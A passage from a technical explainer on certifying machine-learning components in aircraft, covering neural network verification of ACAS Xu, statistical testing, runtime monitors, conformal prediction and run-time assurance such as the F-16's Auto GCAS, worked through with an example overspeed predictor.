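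Some of the proofs cover very little. Property 3 applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they will collide in less than a second, and even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Failing this property would show a serious fault, but a network could pass and still give its first warning too late. Boniol and colleagues found that the networks they tested from this set often departed from the table when a manoeuvre was necessary.

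Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. At one of their five test points, the proof took 6 seconds when each scaled input could vary by up to 0.01, and about four hours when it could vary by up to 0.1. At another, no change of up to 0.025 altered the advisory, but a change of 0.05 could. Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It corrects accumulated rounding errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its proofs are still not fully rigorous.

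All of these properties concern advisories, and none concerns the limits of the aircraft that has to follow them. The inputs do not include weight, altitude, flap position or load factor, so the networks cannot take those limits into account. A "strong" advisory asks for a turn of 3 degrees per second. At Mach 0.78 and 35,000 feet, where the example jet's true airspeed is about 450 knots (231 metres per second), that requires

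tan φ = 0.0524 × 231 / 9.81 ≈ 1.24

which is a bank of 51 degrees and a load factor of about 1.6 g. At the buffet ceiling that EASA accepts, the wing may start to shake at 1.3 g. The advisory could be exactly right for avoiding the intruder and still take the jet past its buffet limit.

### What verification tools can do now

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven tools finished that year's competition, which had 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses straight-line bounds like the one in the hand-worked example, splits cases where the bounds are too loose, and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

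| Problem set | Parameters per network | Inputs that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts, from Collins Aerospace | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The time limits for all the questions in a set can total at most six hours, so tools are now allowed far less time for ACAS Xu than the ten days Reluplex needed. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and a tool may leave questions unanswered.

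The largest network has about ten thousand times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but the questions about it are much narrower. Each starts from one photograph, and the easiest lets a single pixel change. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, covers almost every encounter an ACAS Xu network might be given. Difficulty therefore depends on the size of the region as well as the size of the network. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

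The example predictor most resembles the Collins networks, which estimate how long a part will last from a series of sensor readings. Collins checks whether the estimate stays nearly the same when some readings change by 5 to 40 per cent, whether it moves in the right direction when the readings rise or fall, and whether it stays within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges. The second kind of check would suit an overspeed predictor well, because the forecast should not be lower if the recent speeds were all higher.

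The stall limit needs an extra step because it involves the square of the speed, and the competition's standard format accepts only linear limits. In a set about electrical power grids, whose limits involve sines and cosines, the network itself calculates each violation. Engineers could do the same with the stall margin by adding (V / 142)² − n as a final layer and checking whether its output can be negative.

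A tool can also be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is much harder to check. So if two tools disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and accept it if it works. An applicant who relies on a proof would have to persuade the authority that the tool is sound.

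### Storing the network's mistakes

When a network replaces a table, engineers can also run it on every entry in the table, note where it is wrong, and store the right answers for those entries. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such systems for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, simplified open-source relatives of the ACAS X family. They call the combination of a network and its corrections table a Safety Net. The software looks in the corrections table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

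| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(One MiB is slightly more than a megabyte.)

The result is correct at every grid point even if the network is poor, because a worse network only makes the correction table larger. EASA wants a bound on how much worse a model may do on new inputs. Here that bound is zero, since the grid contains no new inputs. For the same reason, Christensen and colleagues could train and test on the same data, which would be a serious mistake with an ordinary predictor.

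They compare the sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need. That comparison overstates the savings, because their own grids are much smaller. HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while a grid for the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network. On the small grids, a plain array with one byte for each advisory would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than the Safety Nets themselves. Christensen and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB. Whether the method saves space on the full system depends on how often a network would be wrong there, which nobody has measured.

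The method runs the network on every input, so it needs a finite set of inputs. Real encounters fall between the grid points, so the software moves each to the nearest point. In HorizontalCAS the angles are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 4 degrees to the left or right gets the advisory for one dead ahead. The original tables avoid abrupt jumps between grid points by interpolating between neighbouring scores. The first Safety Nets study, in 2021, used formal verification to check the network over whole boxes of inputs, including the space between points. It covered only fixed speeds and a single value of the time remaining, but still had 304,000 boxes to check.

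The example predictor could not use a Safety Net. If it takes four quantities once per second for 30 seconds, it has 120 inputs, and even ten possible values for each would give 10¹²⁰ combinations, too many to check. There is also no table of right answers to compare its predictions with, because what the jet does next depends on the crew and the weather.

### How many tests without a failure

Statistical testing works with a network of any size and needs no access to its parameters. Engineers draw inputs at random from the conditions in which the model will operate, count the failures, and calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent trials is (1 − p)ᴺ. For 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 1 per cent, so

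N ≥ ln 0.01 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6 / p

Showing that a model's failure rate is at most one in a thousand therefore takes about 4,600 trials without a failure, and showing one in a billion takes about 4.6 billion. If one trial fails, the first figure rises to about 6,600. If the engineers retrain the model to fix the failure, they have a new model and must start the trials again.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose statistical tests of this general kind as a basis for regulating AI. An authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions it applies to, and the developer then has to show that the system meets it. Their example is an automatic braking system for cars, for which they borrow aviation's threshold of one failure in a billion hours. To bound the failure rate they use Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of numbers between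 0 and 1. Even if the measured failure rate is zero, it requires

N ≥ ln 100 / (2p²) ≈ 2.3 / p²

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials, if none fails | Trials with Hoeffding's inequality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 23 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Running 4.6 billion trials at a million per second would take 77 minutes, while running 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take about 73,000 years. The difference is large because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the fact that failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative and may lead developers to reject systems that are safe enough.

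For each test input, their method makes many slightly altered copies and records how confident the network is in its highest-scoring wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the tail to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. This can give an estimate for failures that never occurred in the sample, but only if the tail has the assumed shape. On small ACAS Xu networks, the estimates were within 1 per cent of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. That is good evidence that the method works for failures that happen fairly often, but it cannot validate a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. Random sampling can also miss a small region of bad inputs, as Levy and Perl point out.

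For an aircraft, suitable trials are usually harder to find than to run. If each trial is an hour of flight, a hundred airliners flying ten hours a day would provide 4,600 trials in under five days and 460,000 in about 15 months. The 460,000 figure corresponds to the rate the FAA allowed for failures affecting the Gulfstream G400's speed margin. The same fleet would need 12,600 years to provide 4.6 billion trials. The hours are also not fully independent, because the same aircraft fly the same routes in the same weather.

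Ordinary flight hours also provide no evidence about missed warnings, because the example predictor can miss a warning only when the jet is about to exceed a limit. To show that it misses fewer than one in a thousand, the team would need about 4,600 independent exceedances with no misses. Most would have to be simulated, so the result would depend on how well the simulator reproduces real exceedances. Statistical testing can expose a poor model much faster than it can establish a very good one. With the 5-knot error assumed earlier, the predictor would fail almost at once, because it misses 16 per cent of cases in which the jet reaches 355 knots.

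### From the network to the aircraft

The hand-worked proof shows that the tiny network never outputs more than 2.2 g. If an autopilot used that output as a command, the aircraft could still exceed its limits, because the proven property leaves out speed and flap position. With the flaps extended, the structural limit is 2.0 g, and at 190 knots the example jet stalls at 1.79 g. A proof also assumes that the inputs are true. The Qantas A330's computers received a false angle of attack marked as valid, and a verified network would have accepted it too.

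In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) argue that analysing a model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses. (DAL stands for design assurance level.) They trace hazards through an imagined system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle. A flight management system combines the estimates and steers through the autopilot.

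Paul and colleagues give two examples of failure at the level of the network. In the first, noise or distortion in an image can make the network's estimate wrong, which can lead to incorrect steering. In the second, a filter blocks an image unlike the training data, as designed, and the network produces no estimate. If this happens to all three cameras at once, for instance in unusual light, the aircraft loses its steering guidance. They classify both outcomes as catastrophic. Checking the network alone would not reveal the second failure, because neither the network nor the filter has malfunctioned.

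The network in their study was kept small so that a verification tool could analyse it. Its input was a cropped image shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels. A proof about this network would cover those 128 brightness values, but would not show that the camera and the shrinking step preserve the relevant information about the runway. All the images came from a flight simulator and showed one runway. The network's squared error was four to six times as large on night images as in other conditions.

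Some tools can verify a network together with equations for the aircraft's motion. They start with a set of possible states, calculate every command the network might give, work out where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeat. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four such tools on 12 problems, including VerticalCAS. For VerticalCAS, the tool has to show that two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. This is a better test of safety than a property of a single advisory, since each advisory in a series could look reasonable and the series could still lead to a collision, for example by switching between climb and descent.

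The proof then also depends on the equations. In this problem the intruder flies level and the pilot responds with accelerations from a fixed set, so the result does not cover a climbing intruder or a pilot who ignores the advisory. The written description also gives the climb and descent advisories in feet per second, although the system uses feet per minute. If the equations contain the same error, the tool would be analysing an aircraft that descends at almost 900 knots.

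To cover the example jet's own envelope, the equations would need its lift, drag, weight, engine response and flap position, with a range for each uncertain value. Wider ranges make the proof apply to more real flights, but they also enlarge the set of possible states at every step. The set may grow to include states that are beyond a limit but that the jet would never reach. The tool then cannot complete the proof, even if the jet is safe.

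*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an FAA-sponsored project, reviews the available methods and concludes that certifying AI for safety-critical use will require significant advances. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on monitoring models in real time. The project ended in September 2024, so its review predates the latest verification tools. Those tools make larger networks easier to check, but they still prove results only for the inputs and equations engineers give them.

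## Checking each prediction in operation

Tests before flight estimate how often a model will be wrong, but they cannot show whether the forecast on the crew's display is wrong. A runtime monitor is a separate check that flags or rejects a model's inputs or outputs during operation. It has to work without the right answer, because nobody can measure the jet's speed ten seconds ahead of time. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, warns that a network can be wrong with high confidence, so engineers cannot use its raw confidence scores to detect failures.

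### Inputs, internal values and outputs

*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (2021) sorts monitors by whether they observe a model's inputs, its intermediate layers or its outputs. For the example predictor, they could work like this:

| Place | Question | Catches | Misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | Are the flaps retracted, the wing free of ice and the sensors in agreement? | flight outside the design domain | bad forecasts inside the domain; conditions nobody listed |
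| Inside the model | Do the network's internal values resemble those from its training flights? | unfamiliar combinations of inputs | errors on flights that look familiar |
| Outputs | Could the wing produce this load factor? Does a separate estimate agree? | impossible or inconsistent forecasts | wrong forecasts that are plausible |

**Inputs.** Most input monitors are lists of rules, so they are easy to build and explain. Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) tested one in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, using a drone with a neural network that detects people on a landing site from camera images. The network's domain covers altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical. Six of the twelve test flights deliberately broke at least one of these limits. On 587 labelled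 images from all the flights, 74 per cent of the network's detections were correct, and it found 51 per cent of the mannequins that stood in for people. On images from inside the domain, the figures were 96 and 87 per cent. The improvement came from discarding images that the same network handled badly, so a drone at 80 metres would have no detector.

On the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the picture. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) hardly changed, but the amount of edges in the image fell from at least 0.1 without the tape to at most 0.01 with it. A monitor that measured only the first three properties would probably have passed the blurred images, so engineers have to anticipate which property a fault will alter.

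**Inside the model.** The network's internal values can reveal that an input is unfamiliar even when it passes every rule. One method, box abstraction, records the values in one of the network's layers each time the network gets a training example right. It sorts these records into groups and stores the minimum and maximum of each value in a group, which define a box. In operation, the monitor rejects an output if the layer's values fall outside every box. Ice on the example jet's wing might trigger a rejection if it changed the pattern of speeds and load factors enough. But a forecast can be wrong even when the values are in the middle of a box.

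The margin functions already provide one output check, which rejects the forecast of 190 knots and 2.2 g. A second check compares the forecast with an independent estimate. If the jet is at 330 knots and gaining 2 knots per second, constant acceleration would take it to 350 knots in ten seconds. A network forecast of 300 knots would be surprising but possible, since the crew may be about to slow down. The monitor should flag the disagreement without rejecting the forecast, because a network that always agreed with the constant-acceleration estimate would be useless.

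A stricter test is possible when the shape of the observed object is known. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies one to a network that finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image. The corners give eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. The software calculates the best-fitting position and orientation, works out where the corners should appear from there, and compares these points with the network's predictions. It scales each difference by the network's stated uncertainty, then adds up the squares. A large total means that no viewpoint fits all four corners. Satellite navigation receivers use the same principle to detect a faulty satellite signal.

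When the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, the totals were clearly separate from those of normal images. (The printed algorithm has its last comparison reversed and would reject the consistent images, but the text describes the test correctly.) If the network's stated uncertainties are too small, ordinary errors set off alarms, and if they are too large, real faults go undetected. The test also misses errors that are perfectly correlated across all the corners, because a different viewpoint can explain them.

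A fault can be too small to fail the test but still cause a significant error. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate a protection level, a bound on the error that could remain after an undetected fault. If this bound is larger than the landing can tolerate, the system becomes unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. In a simulation one kilometre from the runway, the bound on the distance to the runway was over 400 metres with four corners and under 26 metres with 30 points. These figures assume that at most one point is faulty at a time and that each point has a one in 10,000 chance of being faulty, a rate that nobody has yet measured for such networks.

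### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, ran three monitors in series on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Only 64 per cent of their 12,212 synthetic training images were inside their design domain, so they discarded the rest. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and kept images of five other runways for validation. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and some of these images were outside the domain. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or located the runway too inaccurately.

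- **The domain monitor** checks the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees steep.
- **The distribution monitor** measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, and rejects the image if any of them is extreme by the standards of the training images.
- **The model monitor** applies box abstraction to the last layer before the network's output.

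The study uses three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Safety gain is the share of all images whose predictions are wrong and rejected, residual hazard is the share whose predictions are wrong but accepted, and availability cost is the share whose predictions are right but rejected. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

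| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Domain and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors nearly halve the residual hazard, but only by rejecting 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut the hazard to 12.0 per cent. The network is still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images the monitors accept, hardly better than the 20 per cent with no monitor. Only the model monitor is noticeably selective. The network is wrong on 38 per cent of the images that monitor rejects.

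Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because combining them improves safety by nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, since monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. Dario and colleagues also conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use, and the figures clearly support this.

The distribution monitor did much better than the model monitor on damaged images. The researchers added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the test images, each at three strengths. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of images. The distribution monitor rejected every image, while the model monitor accepted nearly all those the network got wrong. One likely reason is that the model monitor examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no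 runway.

The distribution monitor also had faults. With the weakest noise, it rejected 99.8 per cent of images, although the network was right on 68 per cent of them. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

If the example predictor warns only when its forecast reaches 350 knots, ordinary errors will hide some overspeeds. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to decide how much earlier it should warn. It makes no assumptions about how the model works or about the shape of its error distribution. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the general method, which a team could apply to the example predictor as follows:

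1. Set aside 999 flights that played no part in training, and pick one forecast at random from each.
2. Subtract each forecast speed from the speed the jet actually reached. A positive error means that the forecast was too low, which is how an overspeed goes unnoticed.
3. Sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
4. For 99 per cent coverage, take the error in position 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990. Suppose it is 12 knots.
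5. Add 12 knots to each new forecast and sound the alarm if the total reaches 350. The alarm therefore sounds when the forecast reaches 338 knots.

If a new flight resembles the 999, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere in the combined list of 1,000. It has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being among the ten largest, so the actual speed exceeds the forecast by more than 12 knots at most 1 per cent of the time. A worse model would need a larger margin for the same guarantee.

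The 1 per cent is an average over new flights and over all the sets of 999 flights the team might have drawn. For a particular set, the long-run rate usually falls between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. The guarantee no longer holds if new flights stop resembling the old ones, for example because the airline changes how its crews fly descents.

More seriously, the guarantee does not cover the rare cases near the limit. If one forecast in a thousand is for a jet about to pass VMO, and the network underestimates the speed by 20 knots each time, these cases would add about one error to the list of 999 and hardly change the 990th. A jet about to reach 355 knots would get a forecast of 335 and no alarm, and the predictor could miss every such overspeed while still meeting its 99 per cent target.

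A guarantee for each individual flight would be much better, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. If the inputs vary continuously, as speeds do, any method that guarantees 99 per cent coverage for every input must give an infinitely wide range at least 99 per cent of the time. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies ways to measure how far a method falls short of this guarantee.

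The team could guarantee coverage for a particular group of flights, such as descents that are already above 330 knots, by calculating a separate margin for that group. Each group needs at least 99 flights for 99 per cent coverage, and with exactly 99, the margin is the largest error among them.

The team could also calibrate the alarm only on flights that went on to exceed the limit, so that the guarantee covers missed warnings directly. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) shows that guaranteeing a miss rate of ε can take as few as 1/ε such flights, or about 100 for 1 per cent. A statistical test with no misses would need about 460, because it gives 99 per cent confidence that one particular alarm achieves that rate, whereas the conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. Most of the 100 flights would still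 have to be simulated.

### A monitor for test pilots

In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) calibrated a monitor on unsafe flights in this way. Test pilots fly aggressive manoeuvres in aircraft whose behaviour engineers know only roughly, and they need to know when to stop.

The study simulates an aircraft using a model from the US Air Force's test pilot school, with linear equations for sideslip (the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side), roll rate and yaw rate. For each run, the program picks the equations' coefficients at random from a known range. The pilot then performs a rudder doublet, pushing the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. A run becomes unsafe if the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor has to raise the alert at least 0.25 seconds before that.

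The monitor takes the last three sets of readings, 0.05 seconds apart, and uses a linear formula to forecast the readings 0.25 seconds ahead. It then compares the forecast with stored examples and calculates

score = (distance to nearest unsafe example)² − (distance to nearest safe example)²

A lower score means the forecast is more like the unsafe runs. The alert threshold is calculated from the scores of 50 unsafe runs, using a method from *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025). For a miss rate of at most 10 per cent, the threshold is the 46th lowest of the 50 scores. With 50 unsafe runs, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below about 2 per cent.

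Feldman and colleagues fitted the monitor to ten different data sets and tested it on 500 runs. Its average miss rate stayed below the chosen maximum. They also measured how often it stayed silent during safe runs, and compared it with four alternatives:

| Alternative | Silence during safe runs, compared with the monitor |
| --- | --- |
| Compare recent readings with the examples, without a forecast | worse |
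| Compress the readings with a standard statistical method instead of forecasting | worse |
| Use only the current sideways acceleration | worse |
| Use only the forecast sideways acceleration | better |

The best method was therefore one of the simplest. It forecasts the limited quantity and compares it with a calibrated threshold, as the example predictor does with its 338-knot threshold. Feldman and colleagues designed their method for limits that are hard to write as a formula, such as those that need a slow structural analysis or a pilot's judgement, but they have not yet tested it on such a limit. For certified limits on speed and load factor, which have formulas, the simple method looks like the better choice.

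The test runs came from the same random range as the calibration runs, so the condition that new flights resemble old ones held by design. A real prototype might behave in ways outside that range. A quarter of a second also gives a pilot very little time to react. The A380's stall warning has to allow for a pilot who reacts one second after the warning, and a pilot with only 0.25 seconds would barely have begun to move the pedals before the aircraft reached the limit.

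### False alarms and late alarms

With the 5-knot standard deviation assumed earlier, lowering the example predictor's alarm from 350 to 338 knots changes how often it sounds:

| Speed the jet will reach | Alarm at a forecast of 350 knots | Alarm at a forecast of 338 knots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 335 knots | 0.1% | 27% |
| 345 knots | 16% | 92% |
| 355 knots | 84% | more than 99.9% |

Overspeeds are rare, so false alarms can outnumber real ones even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is about to exceed VMO, and the alarm catches 99 per cent of such flights but also sounds on 2 per cent of the others. In 1,000 flights, crews would get about 20 false alarms and one real one, and they might reasonably start to ignore them all. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which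 a monitor is so strict that it warns about every input, and the monitored network is safe but performs badly.

Requiring several forecasts in a row to agree would remove some false alarms but delay real ones. If the jet is gaining 2.5 knots per second, an accurate forecast reaches 338 knots when the jet is at 313, 14.8 seconds before it passes VMO. Waiting for three forecasts, one second apart, takes 2 of those seconds. A crew that takes 3 seconds to react would then have 9.8 seconds left to slow down, which is probably enough. A sudden gust could add 15 knots in a second or two, and no forecast from earlier data would predict it.

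An alarm that sounds one second before the limit is of little use to the crew, but a test that checks only whether it sounded would count it as a success. Tests should therefore set a deadline for each alarm. Feldman and colleagues count any alarm less than 0.25 seconds before the limit as a miss.

### Faults shared by the monitor and the model

A monitor that uses the same sensor as the model will be affected by the same sensor faults. Suppose the airspeed reads 15 knots low. When the jet reaches 355 knots, both the predictor and the monitor receive 340. The forecast is also about 15 knots too low, so it passes the limit check. Ten seconds later, the forecast matches the faulty reading, so the accuracy records don't show the error either. The computers in the Qantas accident also acted on false data.

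Comparing airspeeds from separate units would expose a fault in one of them. If all the units are wrong at once, for example because ice has blocked their probes, the monitor needs a different kind of measurement. Satellite ground speed, corrected for wind, would reveal a 15-knot error if the wind estimate is accurate to within a few knots.

The monitor should preferably also run on its own computer, as the suspected A320 fault suggests. Torens and colleagues did not use independent hardware in their drone tests, but they note that it matters for certification.

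A second network that learned from the same flights as the first is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because it may fail in the same conditions and give the same wrong answer. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* describes a NASA system in which a network steers an aircraft along the runway centreline while a monitor runs alongside it. According to Torens and colleagues, the monitor can switch to a different network or to a conventional backup controller. The conventional controller is less likely to share the steering network's weaknesses.

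### What to do with a rejected prediction

When a monitor rejects the example predictor's forecast, the display should show that no forecast is available and why. An empty display would be dangerous because the crew could take it to mean that no overspeed is coming. The jet's conventional overspeed warning keeps working, and the recorder should save the rejected forecast and its inputs for the engineers.

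Continuing to show the last good forecast would be a mistake. If the jet is gaining 2.5 knots per second, a five-second-old forecast is already 12.5 knots too low, which is more than the conformal margin. If the inputs are sound and only the network has failed, the display could show a clearly labelled constant-acceleration estimate instead. The network's forecasts should return only after the inputs have passed every check for several seconds, or the display may flicker between the two.

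Rejecting an output does more harm when the aircraft depends on it. An air taxi that cannot confirm that its landing site is clear could hover and try again, go to another site or ask a pilot for help. Torens and colleagues point out that repeated false detections could use up these options, and that somebody could cause such detections deliberately. The runway-steering system that Paul and colleagues analysed tolerates rejections even less well, because it loses its guidance if a filter blocks all three camera images at once. Its designers would need a working backup before they could let a monitor reject images freely. The example predictor's monitor can be much stricter, because the crew loses only some early warning when a forecast is rejected.

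## Correcting unsafe commands in flight

When a monitor rejects a command instead of a forecast, the aircraft still needs a command to follow. A safety filter provides one by replacing or altering the unsafe command so that the aircraft stays inside its limits. Suppose the example jet also has a learned autopilot, a network that outputs the load factor the jet should fly.

### Why the present state is not enough

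Suppose the jet must stay above an altitude floor. It is 200 feet above the floor at 300 knots, on a path 20 degrees below the horizon. Its margin, h = H − H_min, is 200 feet, so a check of its present state passes. But it is descending at 173 feet per second and cannot level off at once. If it pulls up at n g from a dive of δ degrees and its speed stays constant, it loses

(V² / g) ln((n − cos δ) / (n − 1))

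of height before it is level. At the structural limit of 2.5 g, that is 314 feet. The jet will go 114 feet through the floor unless it breaks its load limit.

An invariant set excludes such states because it contains only those from which the available controls can keep the aircraft within its limits indefinitely. At 300 knots, the jet is in this set if it is at least 80 feet above the floor in a 10-degree dive, 314 feet in a 20-degree dive or 681 feet in a 30-degree dive, because it can then level off without going below the floor and stay level.

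The definition requires only that a safe action exists. The learned autopilot might not output it, so the filter has to intervene before the jet leaves the set.

The available manoeuvre determines the size of the set. An aircraft that could pull 5 g would need only 119 feet to recover from the 20-degree dive. At 190 knots, the example jet stalls at 1.79 g, so it cannot pull 2.5 g. A gentler pull-up at 1.6 g would take 306 feet.

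Calculating the largest invariant set is usually impractical. Singletary and colleagues describe an aircraft's motion with eight quantities, and a grid with 100 values of each would have 10¹⁶ points. Engineers therefore often choose one backup manoeuvre and use the set of states from which it works. This set may be smaller than the largest one, but a computer can check whether the aircraft is in it by simulating the manoeuvre.

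### The Simplex arrangement

In the Simplex architecture, a simple verified controller takes over from a complex unverified one when the aircraft gets too close to a limit. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. Engineers now usually call the general approach run-time assurance. It has four main parts:

- **The complex function** flies the aircraft in normal conditions. Here it is the learned autopilot.
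- **The safety monitor** checks whether the aircraft is still in the invariant set, with some room to spare.
- **The recovery function** is a simple controller that performs the backup manoeuvre.
- **The switch** chooses which of the two controllers' commands reaches the aircraft.

Engineers must verify the last three parts but not the network. For the example jet, the recovery function could be a 2.5 g pull-up. If the monitor and switch take a second to react, the jet loses another 173 feet in the 20-degree dive, so the monitor must act at 487 feet instead of 314. It should also wait for a larger margin before returning control to the network. Otherwise the network could immediately dive again, and control would switch back and forth.

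ASTM F3269 is the standard for this arrangement. The standards organisation ASTM first published it in 2017, and the current edition is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). Its appendices contain several worked examples, including a machine-learning autopilot.

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function need the assurance level required for the complex function's job. If an autopilot failure could be catastrophic, all three need level A. They must also use only assured data or data that has passed consistency checks.

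The approach also requires that, at every point where the network may operate, some monitor can detect its misbehaviour and some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. A 2.5 g pull-up alone would not meet this requirement at 190 knots. The designers could add the gentler pull-up or prohibit the learned autopilot from operating at that speed.

Developers can update the network after certification with few changes to the approval, because the safety case depends on the parts around it. ASTM wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft, though it may also suit parts of crewed ones. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about neural networks directly.

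### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known deployed example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It supervises a human pilot and contains no machine learning. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls 5 g at the last moment. The pilot can override it.

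The system is designed to act late. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* states that it should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. It waits until after a human pilot would have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying.

Popular Science reported two cases from 2020 in which pilots lost consciousness under high g. The system activated about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and about 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. By the formula above, a 5 g pull-up from a 60-degree dive at 500 knots takes about 2,600 feet, not counting the roll, so these heights are reasonable for a fighter.

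Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, says it has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s. The totals may be out of date, because they also appear on a company page that refers to 2020 as a future year. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

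This is strong evidence that a simple automatic manoeuvre can save an aircraft when the controller it supervises has failed completely. But the totals leave out unnecessary pull-ups and crashes that the system failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system is effective against 98 per cent of flights into terrain, which used to cause three quarters of F-16 deaths. The 98 per cent figure comes from one of the system's developers.

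### A learned taxiing controller

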